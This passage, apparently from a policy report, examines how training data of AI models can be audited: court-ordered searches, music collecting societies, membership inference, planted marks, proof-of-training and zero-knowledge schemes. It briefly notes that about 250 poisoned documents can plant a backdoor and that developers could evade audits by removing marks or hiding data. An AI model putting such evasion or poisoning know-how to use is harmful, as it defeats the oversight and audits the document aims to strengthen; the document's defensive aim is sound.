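Courts have given copyright owners much deeper access to training data than a royalty audit would. The best-known example is the lawsuit that *The New York Times* brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, which other newspapers later joined. OpenAI agreed to let the newspapers' lawyers and experts search its training data for the newspapers' articles, and set up two virtual machines (computers simulated in software) for them to use.

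The newspapers' search for their articles in OpenAI's training data was slow. In November 2024, almost eleven months after the *Times* sued, the newspapers' lawyers told the court in a letter that they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours on it since the start of the month. On 14 November, OpenAI's engineers had erased the programs and search results stored on one of the machines used for the search. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the original folder structure and file names, so the newspapers could not use it to show where their articles appeared in the training data and had to repeat about a week's work.

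The newspapers' lawyers did not accuse OpenAI of deleting the material on purpose. They argued that OpenAI was in the best position to search its own datasets. OpenAI blamed a change the newspapers had requested to the machine's settings. It said the change had affected a drive meant only for temporary storage, and that it had no reason to think any files were lost.

By both accounts, the newspapers' experts were working on machines controlled by the company under investigation and had no complete copy of their own results. A safety auditor in that position would need to store search programs and logs where the developer could not change them.

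The conditions for inspecting training data can be strict. In a separate case that book authors brought against OpenAI in California, the two sides agreed in 2024 that the authors' representatives would inspect the data at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a secured computer without internet access. The representatives could not bring in phones or recording devices, and they could take notes but not copy the training data into them.

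Such rules protect trade secrets and reduce the risk that a valuable dataset will leak. But they prevent other researchers from repeating the search, and a protective order limits what the lawyers can say about the results. The public may learn that a search took place and see a few redacted findings in court papers. The list of books from the Anthropic settlement became public only because people needed it to claim their money.

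An inspection also depends on the data still existing. Court papers unsealed in 2024 in another lawsuit brought by authors showed that OpenAI had deleted two collections of books it had used to train GPT-3. The company said it deleted them because it no longer used them. If OpenAI had been required to keep the files, or at least their fingerprints, for several years after the model's release, auditors would have had something to inspect.

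The lawyers' purpose also limits what they look for. A newspaper's experts search for its articles and have no reason to look for leaked test questions or papers on dangerous viruses. Even if they found such material, the protective order would generally stop them from passing it to a safety researcher.

### Who keeps the money nobody claims

A collecting society that held training records would need to be trustworthy, and critics of the MLC doubt its handling of money. The longest-running dispute is over unmatched and unclaimed royalties, which the MLC must hold for at least three years before dividing them among the owners it has already paid.

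The MLC plans to start with the remainder from January 2021 and then distribute another month's remainder every month. It will do the calculation separately for each service and type of subscription. Suppose it received $100,000 for one type of subscription on one service and has paid out $90,000. The remaining $10,000, which unidentified songs earned, will go to the owners of the identified songs instead. The owners of a song that earned $900, or 1 per cent of the $90,000, will get 1 per cent of the remainder, which is another $100, plus interest.

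Owners of popular, well-registered songs will benefit most, and their publishers help run the MLC. Publishers hold ten of the 14 voting seats on its board. US Representative Scott Fitzgerald pointed out in a letter, quoted in Castle's *2026 Music Predictions*, that all ten were also on the board of the publishers' trade association in 2023 and 2024. Songwriters' groups complained in 2021 that the Copyright Office had failed to address this conflict of interest, according to Billboard's *Copyright Office Recommends MLC's Distribution of Pre-2021 Unmatched Royalties Not Occur for* (2021).

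They did win a delay. The Songwriters Guild of America's *U.S. Copyright Office Hands Music Creators a Victory* reports that the office recommended waiting at least five years after owners could first claim their works online. The MLC replies to its critics that Congress ordered these payments. It also publishes monthly figures on the remaining money, and it has more than halved the unmatched royalties for 2021 since early 2022. Its board has poor incentives, but that record makes it unlikely that the MLC is deliberately failing to look for owners.

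The payments could still affect the quality of the data. Once the MLC has divided the money for a given month, fewer people will have a financial reason to identify the songs in the remaining recordings.

Castle, a persistent critic, also objects to how the MLC invests the money it holds. The MLC's tax return for 2023 showed that its publicly traded securities grew from $805 million to $1.21 billion during the year. The MLC said this included operating funds, royalties awaiting payment, and royalties that it could not yet distribute and had to earn interest on. About a third of the increase came from $131 million that the MLC moved out of savings.

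Castle replies that the law requires the MLC to keep unmatched royalties in an interest-bearing account and pay owners interest at a set rate. The law doesn't mention investing in securities. He asks who keeps the profit if the investments earn more than that rate, and who covers the shortfall if they earn less. His questions are reasonable, but the total alone doesn't show that the MLC took large risks, because the tax category includes government bonds as well as shares.

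### The Copyright Office's review

The Copyright Office considered these complaints in its first review of the MLC, which began in January 2024. The office received more than sixty comments, most of them strongly in favour of keeping the MLC (U.S. Copyright Office, 2026). Fitzgerald wanted the office to attach conditions, including more openness about investments. The Artist Rights Institute (2025) also asked for conditions, and wanted the office to judge the MLC against other countries' societies, such as Canada's CMRRA, which reports matching 93 per cent.

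*Reply Submission of the Mechanical Licensing Collective* (2024) maintained that the MLC still met every legal requirement. The office agreed in June 2026 and kept the MLC in place. It also recommended that the MLC improve its database tools, disclose match-rate data more fully and be more transparent about investments. The next review should begin in January 2029.

The MLC's match rate, at about 92 per cent, appears to be one percentage point below CMRRA's, but that difference means little unless both societies count unclaimed shares, old royalties and repeated attempts in the same way. Even with comparable figures, an auditor of training data would need the match rate by number of recordings.

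The complaints about database tools also matter to outside researchers. According to PolicyRisk's *Copyright Office Keeps Music Royalty Collectives in Place* (2026), commenters told the office that problems with data formats and automated access made the database harder for smaller users to work with. Some also complained that a tool for resolving excess claims covered only claims from the previous 90 days.

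The U.S. Copyright Office can go beyond recommendations. When the MLC adopted a policy on who receives royalties after a songwriter reclaims a copyright, the office found that the policy conflicted with earlier guidance and began a rulemaking in 2022 to address the conflict. Few collecting societies have a public regulator that reviews them so closely.

### Staged use in Spain and doubtful licences in the Nordic countries

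A scandal at the Spanish society SGAE involved a kind of fraud that accurate usage reports cannot prevent. In 2017 police searched its offices while investigating a scheme known as *la rueda*, or "the wheel". Investigators alleged that some members had registered large numbers of trivial or barely altered pieces of music and worked with people at television channels to get them broadcast in the middle of the night. The broadcasts had very few viewers but earned a large share of the society's television royalties.

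CISAC, the international confederation of societies, expelled SGAE for a year in May 2019 over its governance and how it distributed money. SGAE's members approved new statutes in 2020, and CISAC later readmitted it.

The channels did broadcast the music, so a log of what they played could have been completely accurate. Paying for each item in a training set could encourage a similar scheme. People could fill websites with inexpensively produced text or music, hoping a crawler would collect it, and the training record would then accurately list material that existed only to earn fees. An auditor would need to know where the items came from and whether many had the same source.

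*Licensing works for AI*, by Viveca Still, an adviser at Finland's finance ministry, examines whether the European directive on collective management allows Nordic societies to sell AI licences for uses that a copyright exception already permits. Still considers it fairly clear that an AI system's output may not include protected works without permission. It is less clear whether training a generative model requires permission, because the scope of the exception for text and data mining is uncertain.

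The Nordic societies maintain that training needs a licence. If courts disagree, the societies could lose both the fees and any right to audit developers, since that right would normally come from the licence.

### What a safety researcher would need

A royalty audit would not tell a researcher whether a developer's filter had removed a particular list of 500 virology papers from its training data. The accountant works for the body that is owed money, looks at payments from previous years and reports in confidence.

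The first change would be to the rules on who can request a check. A regulator could order one, or a licence could let a society appoint an auditor on behalf of approved researchers. The web radio rules already allow the two sides to agree on other methods of verification, so a similar contract could include a technical inspection. The developer would have to accept it, though, and the inspection would cover unlicensed data only if the contract provided for that.

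The confidentiality terms would need to permit safety research as well as royalty collection, but the researcher wouldn't need access to the dataset. The auditor could search the developer's files for the 500 papers on a secured machine and report how many it found, in which version of the data and at which stage of training. For hazardous papers, the auditor might publish only the total, so that the report didn't help readers find them.

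An accountant could check that the developer's logs were complete, but someone else would have to search for altered copies and interpret the matches. They would also need different thresholds for a serious error. SoundExchange's licensees pay for an audit only if they underpaid by at least 10 per cent. But 250 documents, a negligible fraction of a language model's training data, can install a backdoor in it, and an accountant who checked a sample for large discrepancies would almost certainly miss them.

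The audit would have to happen before the model's release, while the developer could still remove the material and retrain. At the end of each training run, the developer would need to freeze its file list and filtering logs and deposit a copy, or at least a hash, with a third party so that any later change could be detected.

Finally, somebody outside the developer would have to receive the result. The auditor could publish a short statement naming the model, describing the search and giving the number of matches and the likely error rate, while keeping the files confidential. The developer could comment on a draft, as SoundExchange's licensees can, but should not be able to block publication.

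## Tests on the trained model

If a developer deposits its file list with a third party at the end of a training run, an auditor can later confirm that nobody has altered the list. The deposit does not show that the list was accurate. The model can be tested for some independent evidence, because training changes how a model responds to the items it learned from.

A developer might add unused items to its list of training data to exaggerate how much licensed or safety-related material went into a model. It might also leave items out to hide its use of pirated books or leaked test questions.

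Padding is easier to detect because the auditor has the listed items and can check whether the model responds to a sample of them as if it had learned from them. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that the same check cannot reveal secret additions, because the auditor does not know which items to try.

### Scoring a single item

Membership inference is a statistical test on a trained model that estimates whether a given item was in its training data. The simplest version uses the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the item. A language model goes through a text one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. For a text of *n* tokens, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, define the loss as:

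−(1/*n*) × the sum of log *p* over all the tokens

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Training lowers the loss on the training text, so a low loss on a text may mean that the model was trained on it. But a formulaic weather report also has a low loss, even if the model was not trained on it.

A reference model that never trained on the text helps separate the two explanations. If the loss is 2.00 under the tested model and 2.05 under the reference, the text scores the difference, 0.05. The weather report would be easy for both models, so it would score close to zero.

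The auditor then chooses a minimum score to count as a match. The true-positive rate is the share of training items that reach it, and the false-positive rate is the share of other items that do. Researchers often summarise a test by its AUC, the probability that a random training item scores higher than a random item from outside the training data. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. A test with a respectable AUC can still be useless for accusing anyone, so the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, such as 1 per cent, is more relevant.

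### Why the early results looked better

Two studies published in 2024 reported AUCs of up to 0.8 on large language models, and many others followed their approach. The researchers generally compared older texts, which served as the training items, with texts from after the model's training cutoff. Meeus and colleagues re-examined six such datasets with a classifier that only counted words and did not use the model. It often did better than the published tests, so those tests may have detected a text's age instead of its use in training.

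*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites the extreme case of a popular benchmark that compared Wikipedia articles from before 2017 with articles from 2023 onwards. A word-counting classifier picked out 94.7 per cent of the older articles while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the newer ones.

For a fairer comparison, Wang and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open models. Its developers shuffled the training text and published its order, along with copies of each model saved during training. Because of the shuffling, text used before a copy was saved differs from text used afterwards only in whether that copy was trained on it. They tried six published tests on models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and none did significantly better than chance.

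Those six tests avoid the compute needed to train reference models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models to find out how well a stronger test could work (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, 2025). They trained each of 128 reference models on a random half of a text collection, so about half of them had seen any given text. They then compared the tested model's loss on a text with the losses of the reference models that had seen it and of those that hadn't. For tested models trained on one pass through the usual amount of text for their size, the AUC stayed below 0.7. For the largest, with about a billion parameters, it was 0.553.

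Repetition made detection easier. When Hayes and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model with two passes over half as much text, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. But few auditors could afford to train 128 copies of a commercial model, and they would need most of its training data to do so.

### An experiment with known answers

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated a late training stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open model whose developer has published both the data and its exact order. They assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, matched by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose which document in each pair to insert. The developer's original run was an almost perfect reference, because it used the same data in the same order except for the substitutions.

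The main results come from 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, with one document from each pair inserted into the training data once. Insertion raised the average probability of each token by about 2 per cent, and in 85.4 per cent of pairs the inserted document gained more than its partner. Training therefore left a trace, but its size varied so much between documents that a test with a 1 per cent false-positive rate detected only 3.8 per cent of the inserted ones. A refined score, which allows for noise within each document, detected 8.8 per cent.

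Suppose an auditor uses the simpler score to screen 100,000 documents, of which 200 were in the training data. The test would correctly flag about eight and wrongly flag about 1,000.

Some documents are much easier to detect than others. With a separate threshold for each source, the test detected 52 per cent of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange but 5.5 per cent of scientific papers. In a smaller set of papers, the detection rate rose with the number of copies, from 6 per cent for one copy to 14 per cent for two, 41 per cent for four and 79 per cent for eight. A widely copied hit song is therefore likely to be easier to detect than an obscure one, and is also more likely to be in a fingerprint database.

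The evidence persisted through the full set of further training stages that turned the model into a chat assistant, with 89 per cent of the average effect remaining. An auditor would still need access to the model's token probabilities, which only some commercial services provide.

### Testing a whole collection

Weak evidence from individual documents becomes stronger when combined. Banaei and colleagues calculated that 13 matched pairs would be enough to detect training on a collection 80 per cent of the time, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. The number of pairs needed depends heavily on the reference model.

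| Reference model | AUC for one document | Pairs needed for a collection |
|---|---|---|
| Original run without the inserted documents | 0.767 | 13 |
| Another run on the same data in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
| Published copy from before this training stage | 0.603 | 87 |

At best, an outside auditor would usually have something like the last of these. Without any reference, no score exceeded an AUC of 0.57.

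The comparison documents matter just as much. Inserting many scientific papers into the training data also made the model better at predicting papers it had never seen, and this improvement was larger than the extra effect of inserting a particular paper. When the researchers compared 13 unseen papers with unseen StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9 per cent of trials. Testing more papers would not have helped, because the two groups differed to begin with.

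*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) describes dataset inference, the usual method for testing whole collections. It combines several membership scores for the suspect texts, does the same for a set the model has not seen, and tests whether the suspect set looks more like training data. Publishers rarely have unpublished articles that otherwise resemble their published ones, so one variant uses synthetic endings to the suspect texts as the comparison set.

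*Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses random strings, such as file hashes, that already appear in some documents. For each real string, the auditor generates 127 new ones in the same format. This gives a well-matched comparison, but few songs or novels contain such strings. An owner could also choose at random which of several similar new texts to publish and hold back the rest, though most owners would probably not delay publication for a possible audit.

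A collecting society could infer from a positive result that a developer had probably used some of its repertoire, but could not identify which works. A negative result is inconclusive, because the test may have missed traces of the repertoire.

A developer that wants to show it did not train on a collection needs a different test. The one in *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2026) relies on the observation that two models not trained on a collection rank its documents in largely the same order of difficulty to predict. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the rank correlation between two Pythia models was 0.84. It fell to 0.25 after the researchers trained one of them further on text that included the articles.

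Shetty and colleagues' test uses a reference model known not to have seen the collection. The auditor trains a copy of this model on both the collection and the tested model's predictions. If the tested model agrees more closely with the reference model than with the copy, it was probably not trained on the collection. The test needs as few as 100 documents, and they report no false positives. But they demonstrated the change in ranking on a small model after an extra six billion tokens. A single pass over a collection, early in a run of trillions of tokens, might change the ranking much less.

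*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a way to identify individual training items while keeping the expected share of false identifications below a chosen limit. Banaei and colleagues' experiment suggests that the resulting set may be very small. With a 5 per cent limit and equal numbers of inserted and other documents, they identified about 54 of the 4,832 inserted documents using their refined score. When inserted documents made up 5 per cent or less of the candidates, they identified almost none.

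### Marks planted before publication

Owners can get stronger evidence by marking their texts before they publish them. Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026), in *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, hide the marks in Unicode characters that do not show on a screen:

1. A trusted body gives the owner a set of random marks, each consisting of a cue and a reply.
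2. The owner picks one at random and embeds it in the documents. Some passages hold the cue without its ending, and others hold that ending followed by the reply. The other marks stay unused.
3. To test a model, the owner enters passages containing the cue and checks whether the model produces the reply.
4. The owner repeats the test with the unused marks and compares the results.

If there are 100 marks and the model has seen none of them, the one embedded in the owner's text has at most a 1 per cent chance of ranking first. The owner therefore knows the risk of a false alarm without finding similar unpublished texts. A reply that appears only occasionally can be enough, because the owner can send many prompts. If it appears 5 per cent of the time, the chance of missing it in 100 independent attempts is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent.

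Li and colleagues fine-tuned two seven-billion-parameter models on blogs, poems and news. Their test detected the marked texts 96.7 per cent of the time with no false positives. When only 40 documents (4 per cent of the fine-tuning set) were marked, the models still reproduced the reply at rates above 28 per cent per document. The marks also survived six standard pipelines for cleaning web text.

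These results are for fine-tuning, and in pre-training a mark would have to compete with far more text. The researchers assumed that the developer would not try to remove the marks, which it could do by deleting invisible characters. Books and articles already in circulation have no marks.

A collecting society would be a natural choice for the trusted body, since societies already issue identifiers. It could mark the public copies of a text and deliver unmarked copies to licensees. A model that produced the reply would then have learned from a public copy, which the licensing records alone could not show.

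Marking music is harder. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* mentions research on watermarking a catalogue so that its use in training can be detected in a model's output. But Sony AI's *Protecting Creator's Rights in the Age of AI* (2025) describes tests in which no audio watermark survived compression by the Descript Audio Codec, a neural codec. Many music generators convert their training audio with neural codecs, so the watermark could disappear before training begins.

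### Proof of training data

Even a planted mark reveals only the use of texts that somebody thought to mark. To find unexpected omissions, an auditor has to check whether the listed data could have produced the model. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud call a procedure for doing this a proof of training data, and their version works as follows:

1. The developer computes a hash of every training item and combines the hashes into a seed, the number that starts a random number generator. The seed determines the model's initial weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one item changes the whole order, so the developer cannot easily devise a different list that fits the finished model.
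2. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights. It later gives them to the auditor with the data and code.
3. The auditor recomputes the seed and tests about 1 per cent of the items in each segment between checkpoints. Models remember items best just after training on them, so each checkpoint should show a jump in performance on the items from the segment before it.
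4. The auditor looks for unusually large changes in the weights, retrains selected segments, and checks that the results come close to the saved checkpoints.

The seed and memory checks add about 1.3 per cent to the computing cost of the original training run. Retraining segments costs extra.

Choi and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, a small language model, with training divided into 18 segments. The memory check detected when they had skipped as little as 5 per cent of the listed items. It did not detect the 5 per cent of extra data, all computer code, that they secretly added to one segment. However, the change in the weights stood out, and retraining the segment revealed the addition.

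The auditor can miss smaller additions. Hardware noise makes two runs on identical data end with slightly different weights, so the auditor has to tolerate small discrepancies. If the change in the weights is also too small to stand out, the auditor must choose segments at random. Retraining two of the 18 would give an 11 per cent chance of including the right one. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors. The method could expose a large undisclosed dataset, but probably not Ana's song or 250 poisoned documents.

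The check also has to cover training from the beginning. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to supply training data, warns that a developer could train on privately scraped data first and on the trust's data afterwards. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model has the same problem, because its proof doesn't cover the earlier training.

The auditor in this scheme sees the training data, code and weights, which developers are reluctant to share. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests running the checks on a neutral computing cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection and no permanent storage. The auditor would keep only hashes of the data and weights.

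A more recent proposal, *Training Witnesses* (2026), has the developer produce an append-only record that shows whether a given item was included or excluded. With the training data and the model, an auditor can check for both padding of the list and undeclared use. With only the model's weights, the auditor can check for undeclared use, such as training on test questions, but cannot verify the full list. The auditor must still specify which items to check.

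### Proofs that keep the data secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the private inputs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to a dataset and a set of weights, proves that training on the dataset produced the weights, and then answers auditors' questions about them. Such a proof could rule out even tiny additions to the dataset, because every training step would have to match the committed data.

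The obstacle is computing time. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one fine-tuning step takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. These figures are for a form of fine-tuning that needs less computation because it changes only a small part added to the model. At that ratio, proving an hour of fine-tuning would take about six weeks on the same hardware. Secure processors are much faster, as Xia and colleagues note, but the auditor then has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

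Proofs that require less computation tend to establish less. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, counting only the main operations. The proving time does not depend on the length of training, because the proof covers only the finished model's loss on texts that the auditor chooses. An auditor could use the proof to run a membership test on Ana's lyrics without seeing the weights, but the result would be as uncertain as that of any other loss-based test.

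The auditor must also choose the texts after the developer has committed to the model. Otherwise the developer could tailor its training to pass the audit. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examined nine earlier schemes and found that most either did not specify when the developer would see the audit data or assumed that the developer's training data or model was trustworthy.

These proofs would work best alongside ownership records. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) suggests using provenance records to establish which datasets a developer was allowed to use, and proofs to establish which batches it used. A proof might show that the developer trained on a file with a certain hash, but someone would still need a registry or a fingerprint to find out that the file contained Ana's song.

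### Which works influenced an output

Attribution means estimating which training items influenced a given output. STIM's licence for AI music uses it to divide some of the money, so mistakes would affect what songwriters earn.

An influence estimate predicts how an output would have changed if the developer had trained the model without a particular item. The direct test is to remove the item, retrain the model and compare the outputs. Doing this for every song in a large catalogue would be too expensive, so researchers use approximations.

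Sony AI's approximation uses unlearning, which adjusts a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not been trained on a chosen item. The researchers trained a text-to-music model on 115,000 tracks and measured how its behaviour changed as they applied unlearning to particular tracks. A larger change suggests that a track had more influence.

Sony AI reports that the method scales to large models and datasets, but its account gives no accuracy figure. Running the method on 115,000 tracks does not show that it correctly identifies the ones that influenced an output. A convincing test would be to retrain the model without the tracks the method ranked highest, and check whether the output changed more than it did after retraining without randomly chosen tracks.

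Similarity search is a simpler method that converts the output and each training track into lists of numbers representing their sound, then ranks the tracks by how close they are to the output. But two songs can sound alike because they share a common chord progression, and a track may influence the rhythms a model generates without resembling any one output.

The music tutorial cites a study in which comparing spectrograms detected reproduced training audio more reliably than comparing such lists of numbers. Sony AI has developed a method called CLEWS that compares segments of about 20 seconds to find different versions of the same piece. Sony AI reports state-of-the-art results on whole tracks and a "breakthrough performance" on segments. These results show how well CLEWS recognises versions, which is useful for finding covers, but they do not measure influence on an AI-generated song.

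Omissions also affect attribution, because these methods can only credit the tracks they are given. If a developer declares 158,000 licensed recordings and conceals another 600,000 from the web, the licensed recordings will also be credited for the influence of the concealed ones. The shares could then be badly wrong even if they add up to 100 per cent.

The evidence from Sony AI supports STIM's warning to its members that attribution is "relatively new and untested" more than it supports STIM's launch promise that revenues could be audited in real time. Monthly or even instant reports would give STIM the estimates sooner but would not make them more accurate. STIM could ask Sureel and other attribution providers to analyse models trained with and without known songs, then compare each provider's estimates with the actual differences in output.

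Another approach records some influences as they happen. The tutorial describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues with a system that generates individual instrument tracks from audio of known origin and logs all the audio it receives. The researchers then searched the output for copies of training tracks that were missing from the log, and found few. On cases that people had judged, their detector had higher precision and recall than the other detectors they tried. The log identifies the audio that shaped a particular piece, but not the recordings the model was originally trained on.

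## What rights records leave out

Attribution methods can credit only the items a developer declares, and rights records can identify only works that somebody has registered. Such works may make up nearly all the training data of a music generator trained on a licensed catalogue, but language models learn mostly from other material. A few developers publish enough about their data for a rough estimate of how much of it collecting societies could recognise.

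### How much of a training set is in a repertoire

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, releases its Olmo language models together with their training data. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes Dolma 3 Mix, a pre-training collection of about six trillion tokens, and gives the shares of its three main sources. The three smaller shares below come from *SwaFlow* (2026), which describes other language models trained on the same collection.

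| Source | Share of tokens | Rights records that might exist |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 76.1% | Some for news and other professional writing, few for anything else |
| Scientific PDFs | 13.6% | DOIs and publishers' records for published papers |
| Code from GitHub | 6.9% | Licence files in the projects, but nothing at a collecting society |
| Mathematical text | 2.6% | Few |
| Preprints | 0.9% | The preprint server's own identifiers |
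| Wikipedia | 0.04% | A free licence, with no society involved |

Dolma 3 Mix has no separate source of books. An earlier collection had one, but *Dolma* (2024) describes its books as public-domain titles from Project Gutenberg, which need no licence. Song lyrics would appear only where a web page or a paper quotes them.

News is the hardest part to estimate, because these totals do not separate newspaper articles from shop pages, forum posts and personal blogs. Let *a* be the fraction of the academic text (the PDFs and preprints together, 14.4 per cent of tokens) that belongs to some society's repertoire, and *b* the same fraction for the web pages. The societies' share of the whole collection, in per cent, is then about:

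14.4 × *a* + 76.1 × *b*

Collecting societies would cover about 5 per cent of the tokens if they represent a quarter of the academic text and 2 per cent of the web text, and about 26 per cent if they represent three quarters of the academic text and 20 per cent of the web text. These shares are guesses, and most of the uncertainty comes from the web pages. Even the higher guess leaves about three quarters of the tokens outside any society's repertoire, mainly ordinary web pages and code.

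An extended collective licence could increase the share of training data that is licensed, but it would add less to the share that appears in rights records, because non-members may never have registered their works.

The totals also give no separate figures for forum posts, users' conversations with chatbots or text that other models wrote, though the web pages include an unknown amount of all three. Developers add more conversations and generated text in later, much smaller stages of training. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.6 billion tokens of this late-stage data for one OLMo 2 model, or 0.03 per cent of its 4.6 trillion training tokens. Like any fine-tuning data, it influences the model's behaviour more than its small share suggests.

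The estimate depends heavily on the developer's choices. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that more than 95 per cent of the 3.9 trillion tokens in the pre-training collection for OLMo 2, the previous generation, came from the web. The collection's main set of academic papers supplied 58.6 billion tokens, or 1.5 per cent, whereas PDFs supplied 13.6 per cent of Dolma 3 Mix. A commercial developer might use far more books than either. The roughly four million distinct works that Anthropic downloaded would come to 400 billion tokens, assuming 100,000 tokens each, or nearly 7 per cent of a collection the size of Dolma 3 Mix. Anthropic says that it did not train its commercial models on those files, so the figure shows only what is possible.

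Professional publishing is small beside the web. By March 2026 the National Library of Norway (2026) had digitised about 685,000 books and 4.7 million newspapers, and counted 160 billion words and punctuation marks in them. That is less than 3 per cent of the token count of Dolma 3 Mix, although a language model would split the same text into somewhat more tokens. Sag (2025), in *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale*, cites a calculation that *The New York Times* would need about 316,000 years to write the 15 trillion tokens used to train Meta's Llama 3.

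Sag concludes that developers could not build cutting-edge models from public-domain and licensed text alone. He expects a collecting society for AI training to pay almost nobody except the large copyright owners, who already have deals. He points out that Reddit sells AI companies access to its users' posts without owning the copyright in them. An auditor can therefore use a forum's contract to identify who supplied text that no collecting society has on file, but not the people who wrote it.

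A small licensed source can have a large role in training because developers can repeat it. The National Library of Norway has a licence to train language models on Norwegian newspapers. According to NbAiLab's *borealis2-26b-a4b-preview*, the documentation for one of those models, the library assembled 47.6 billion words of training text. Newspapers that appear to be the licensed ones supply 6.4 billion of those words, or 13 per cent. Their share was 10 per cent before the library repeated text in less common languages. It used ten copies of everything in Nynorsk, the less widely used of Norway's two written standards. A usage report that listed each article once would not show this repetition.

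### Rights records and the auditor's questions

A typical rights record holds a title, an identifier, the owners' names and shares, the countries and dates their claims cover, and sometimes a fingerprint. How much these fields help depends on what the auditor is looking for.

Rights records are little help in finding benchmark questions that have leaked into training data, because researchers usually post benchmarks on code-sharing or data-sharing sites and have no reason to register them with a collecting society. They are more useful for school and university exams, because an auditor can use an ISBN to find the right edition of a textbook that reprints the questions. But the records have no field for individual questions, so the auditor would still have to get the book and search the training data for its text.

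Rights records are most useful for finding hazardous research in training data, since most journals give each paper a DOI and have a publisher who can supply a clean copy. An auditor with a list of 500 virology papers could use those copies to search the data. But the records contain no assessment of danger. A developer that deleted everything unlicensed would remove a harmless page about houseplants but keep a licensed microbiology textbook, which may contain instructions the developer should filter out.

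An attacker has no reason to register a poisoned web page, but the owners of most harmless pages have no reason to register theirs either. An auditor looking for poisoned pages would therefore hardly shorten the search by setting aside every document that has a rights record. Scientific PDFs make up only about 2 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3 Mix, although they hold 13.6 per cent of the tokens because they are long. Even if a register covered all of them, the auditor would have more than 3.6 billion documents left. To trace the attacker, the auditor would want each page's web address, collection date and a hash of its text, which belong in a crawler's log. Files that come straight from a publisher carry less risk, because an attacker would first have to deceive its editors or break into its systems.

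Rights registries don't list child abuse images, because nobody registers them to collect royalties. The check of LAION-5B for such images relied on hashes of known images and on the web addresses in the dataset. A photographer's rights record doesn't include an assessment of whether the picture is illegal or the location of each copy. A picture agency's records might occasionally help to clear a false match by showing who took a photograph and when.

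The publication date can rule out model-generated text in older works, since no large language model wrote a novel that came out in 2005. For recent works, the rights record names whoever claims to be the author and has no standard place to name a model that wrote some of the text. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Tracing the Data Trail* that training on generated text adds a second layer of unknown sources, because the model that produced the text had undisclosed training data of its own. A developer that generates text for its own use also has no outside owner to pay, and so no reason to report the text to a collecting society.

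**Personal data.** A newspaper's rights records cover the publisher and the journalist, but not the people in the story. They do identify someone to contact, which is useful under the Norwegian licence. That licence, the *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* (2026), is between the National Library and Kopinor, the Norwegian collecting society for text. It allows rights holders to list articles for removal because of data protection, defamation or other concerns. They update the list every three months and must clearly identify each item. The library deletes the articles from its training text and keeps a list of deletions, which the rights holders can inspect.

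The list is close to the item-by-item record an auditor would want, but it covers only the articles the library removed. A person named in an article has no right under the agreement to see the list or add to it. Deletion also affects only future training, so a model the library has already released does not change.

### Checking a suspicious copy

A rights record may help an auditor more after they find something suspicious than while they are searching for it. Suppose a training set contains a medical paper that recommends ten times the usual dose of a drug. The error might come from the authors, from scanning, or from someone who altered the paper and posted it online. The DOI leads to the publisher, who has the original and can say when it appeared and whether the journal later corrected or retracted it. If the original gives the normal dose, the auditor knows that the text changed after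 publication.

The publisher may also be able to say whether it delivered that file to the developer. If it did not, the developer must have obtained the copy elsewhere, and the auditor can check where else the developer used the same source.

Old versions matter because web sources change. Hohensinner and colleagues note that earlier versions of a data source may become inaccessible. A publisher with dated copies can supply earlier versions of its own works, but nobody keeps an authoritative copy of most forum posts or product pages. Even an accurate record of a medical paper's owner and date could not show that its advice was safe, so an auditor would also need a doctor to judge the original.

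### Archives of code and text

Some institutions keep the content itself. Software Heritage, which the French research institute Inria launched in 2016, archives publicly available source code and its development history. It identifies each file by a hash of its contents, so anyone with a copy can compute the identifier, which is not possible with an ISRC or an ISBN.

If a developer listed the Software Heritage identifiers of its training code, an auditor could retrieve the same files from the archive, even if the programmers had since deleted them from GitHub. Programmers would not have to register anything. But each identifier is an exact hash, so it matches only unaltered copies.

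Searching for passages instead of whole files avoids part of this problem. Liu and colleagues built OLMoTrace to find passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in its training data. It covers 3.2 billion documents from all stages of an OLMo 2 model's training. The software indexes the text by sorting every position according to the words that follow it, much as a dictionary sorts its entries. It can then find a phrase by repeatedly halving the part of the list where the phrase must be. Searching a single list of 4.6 trillion positions this way would take about 42 steps.

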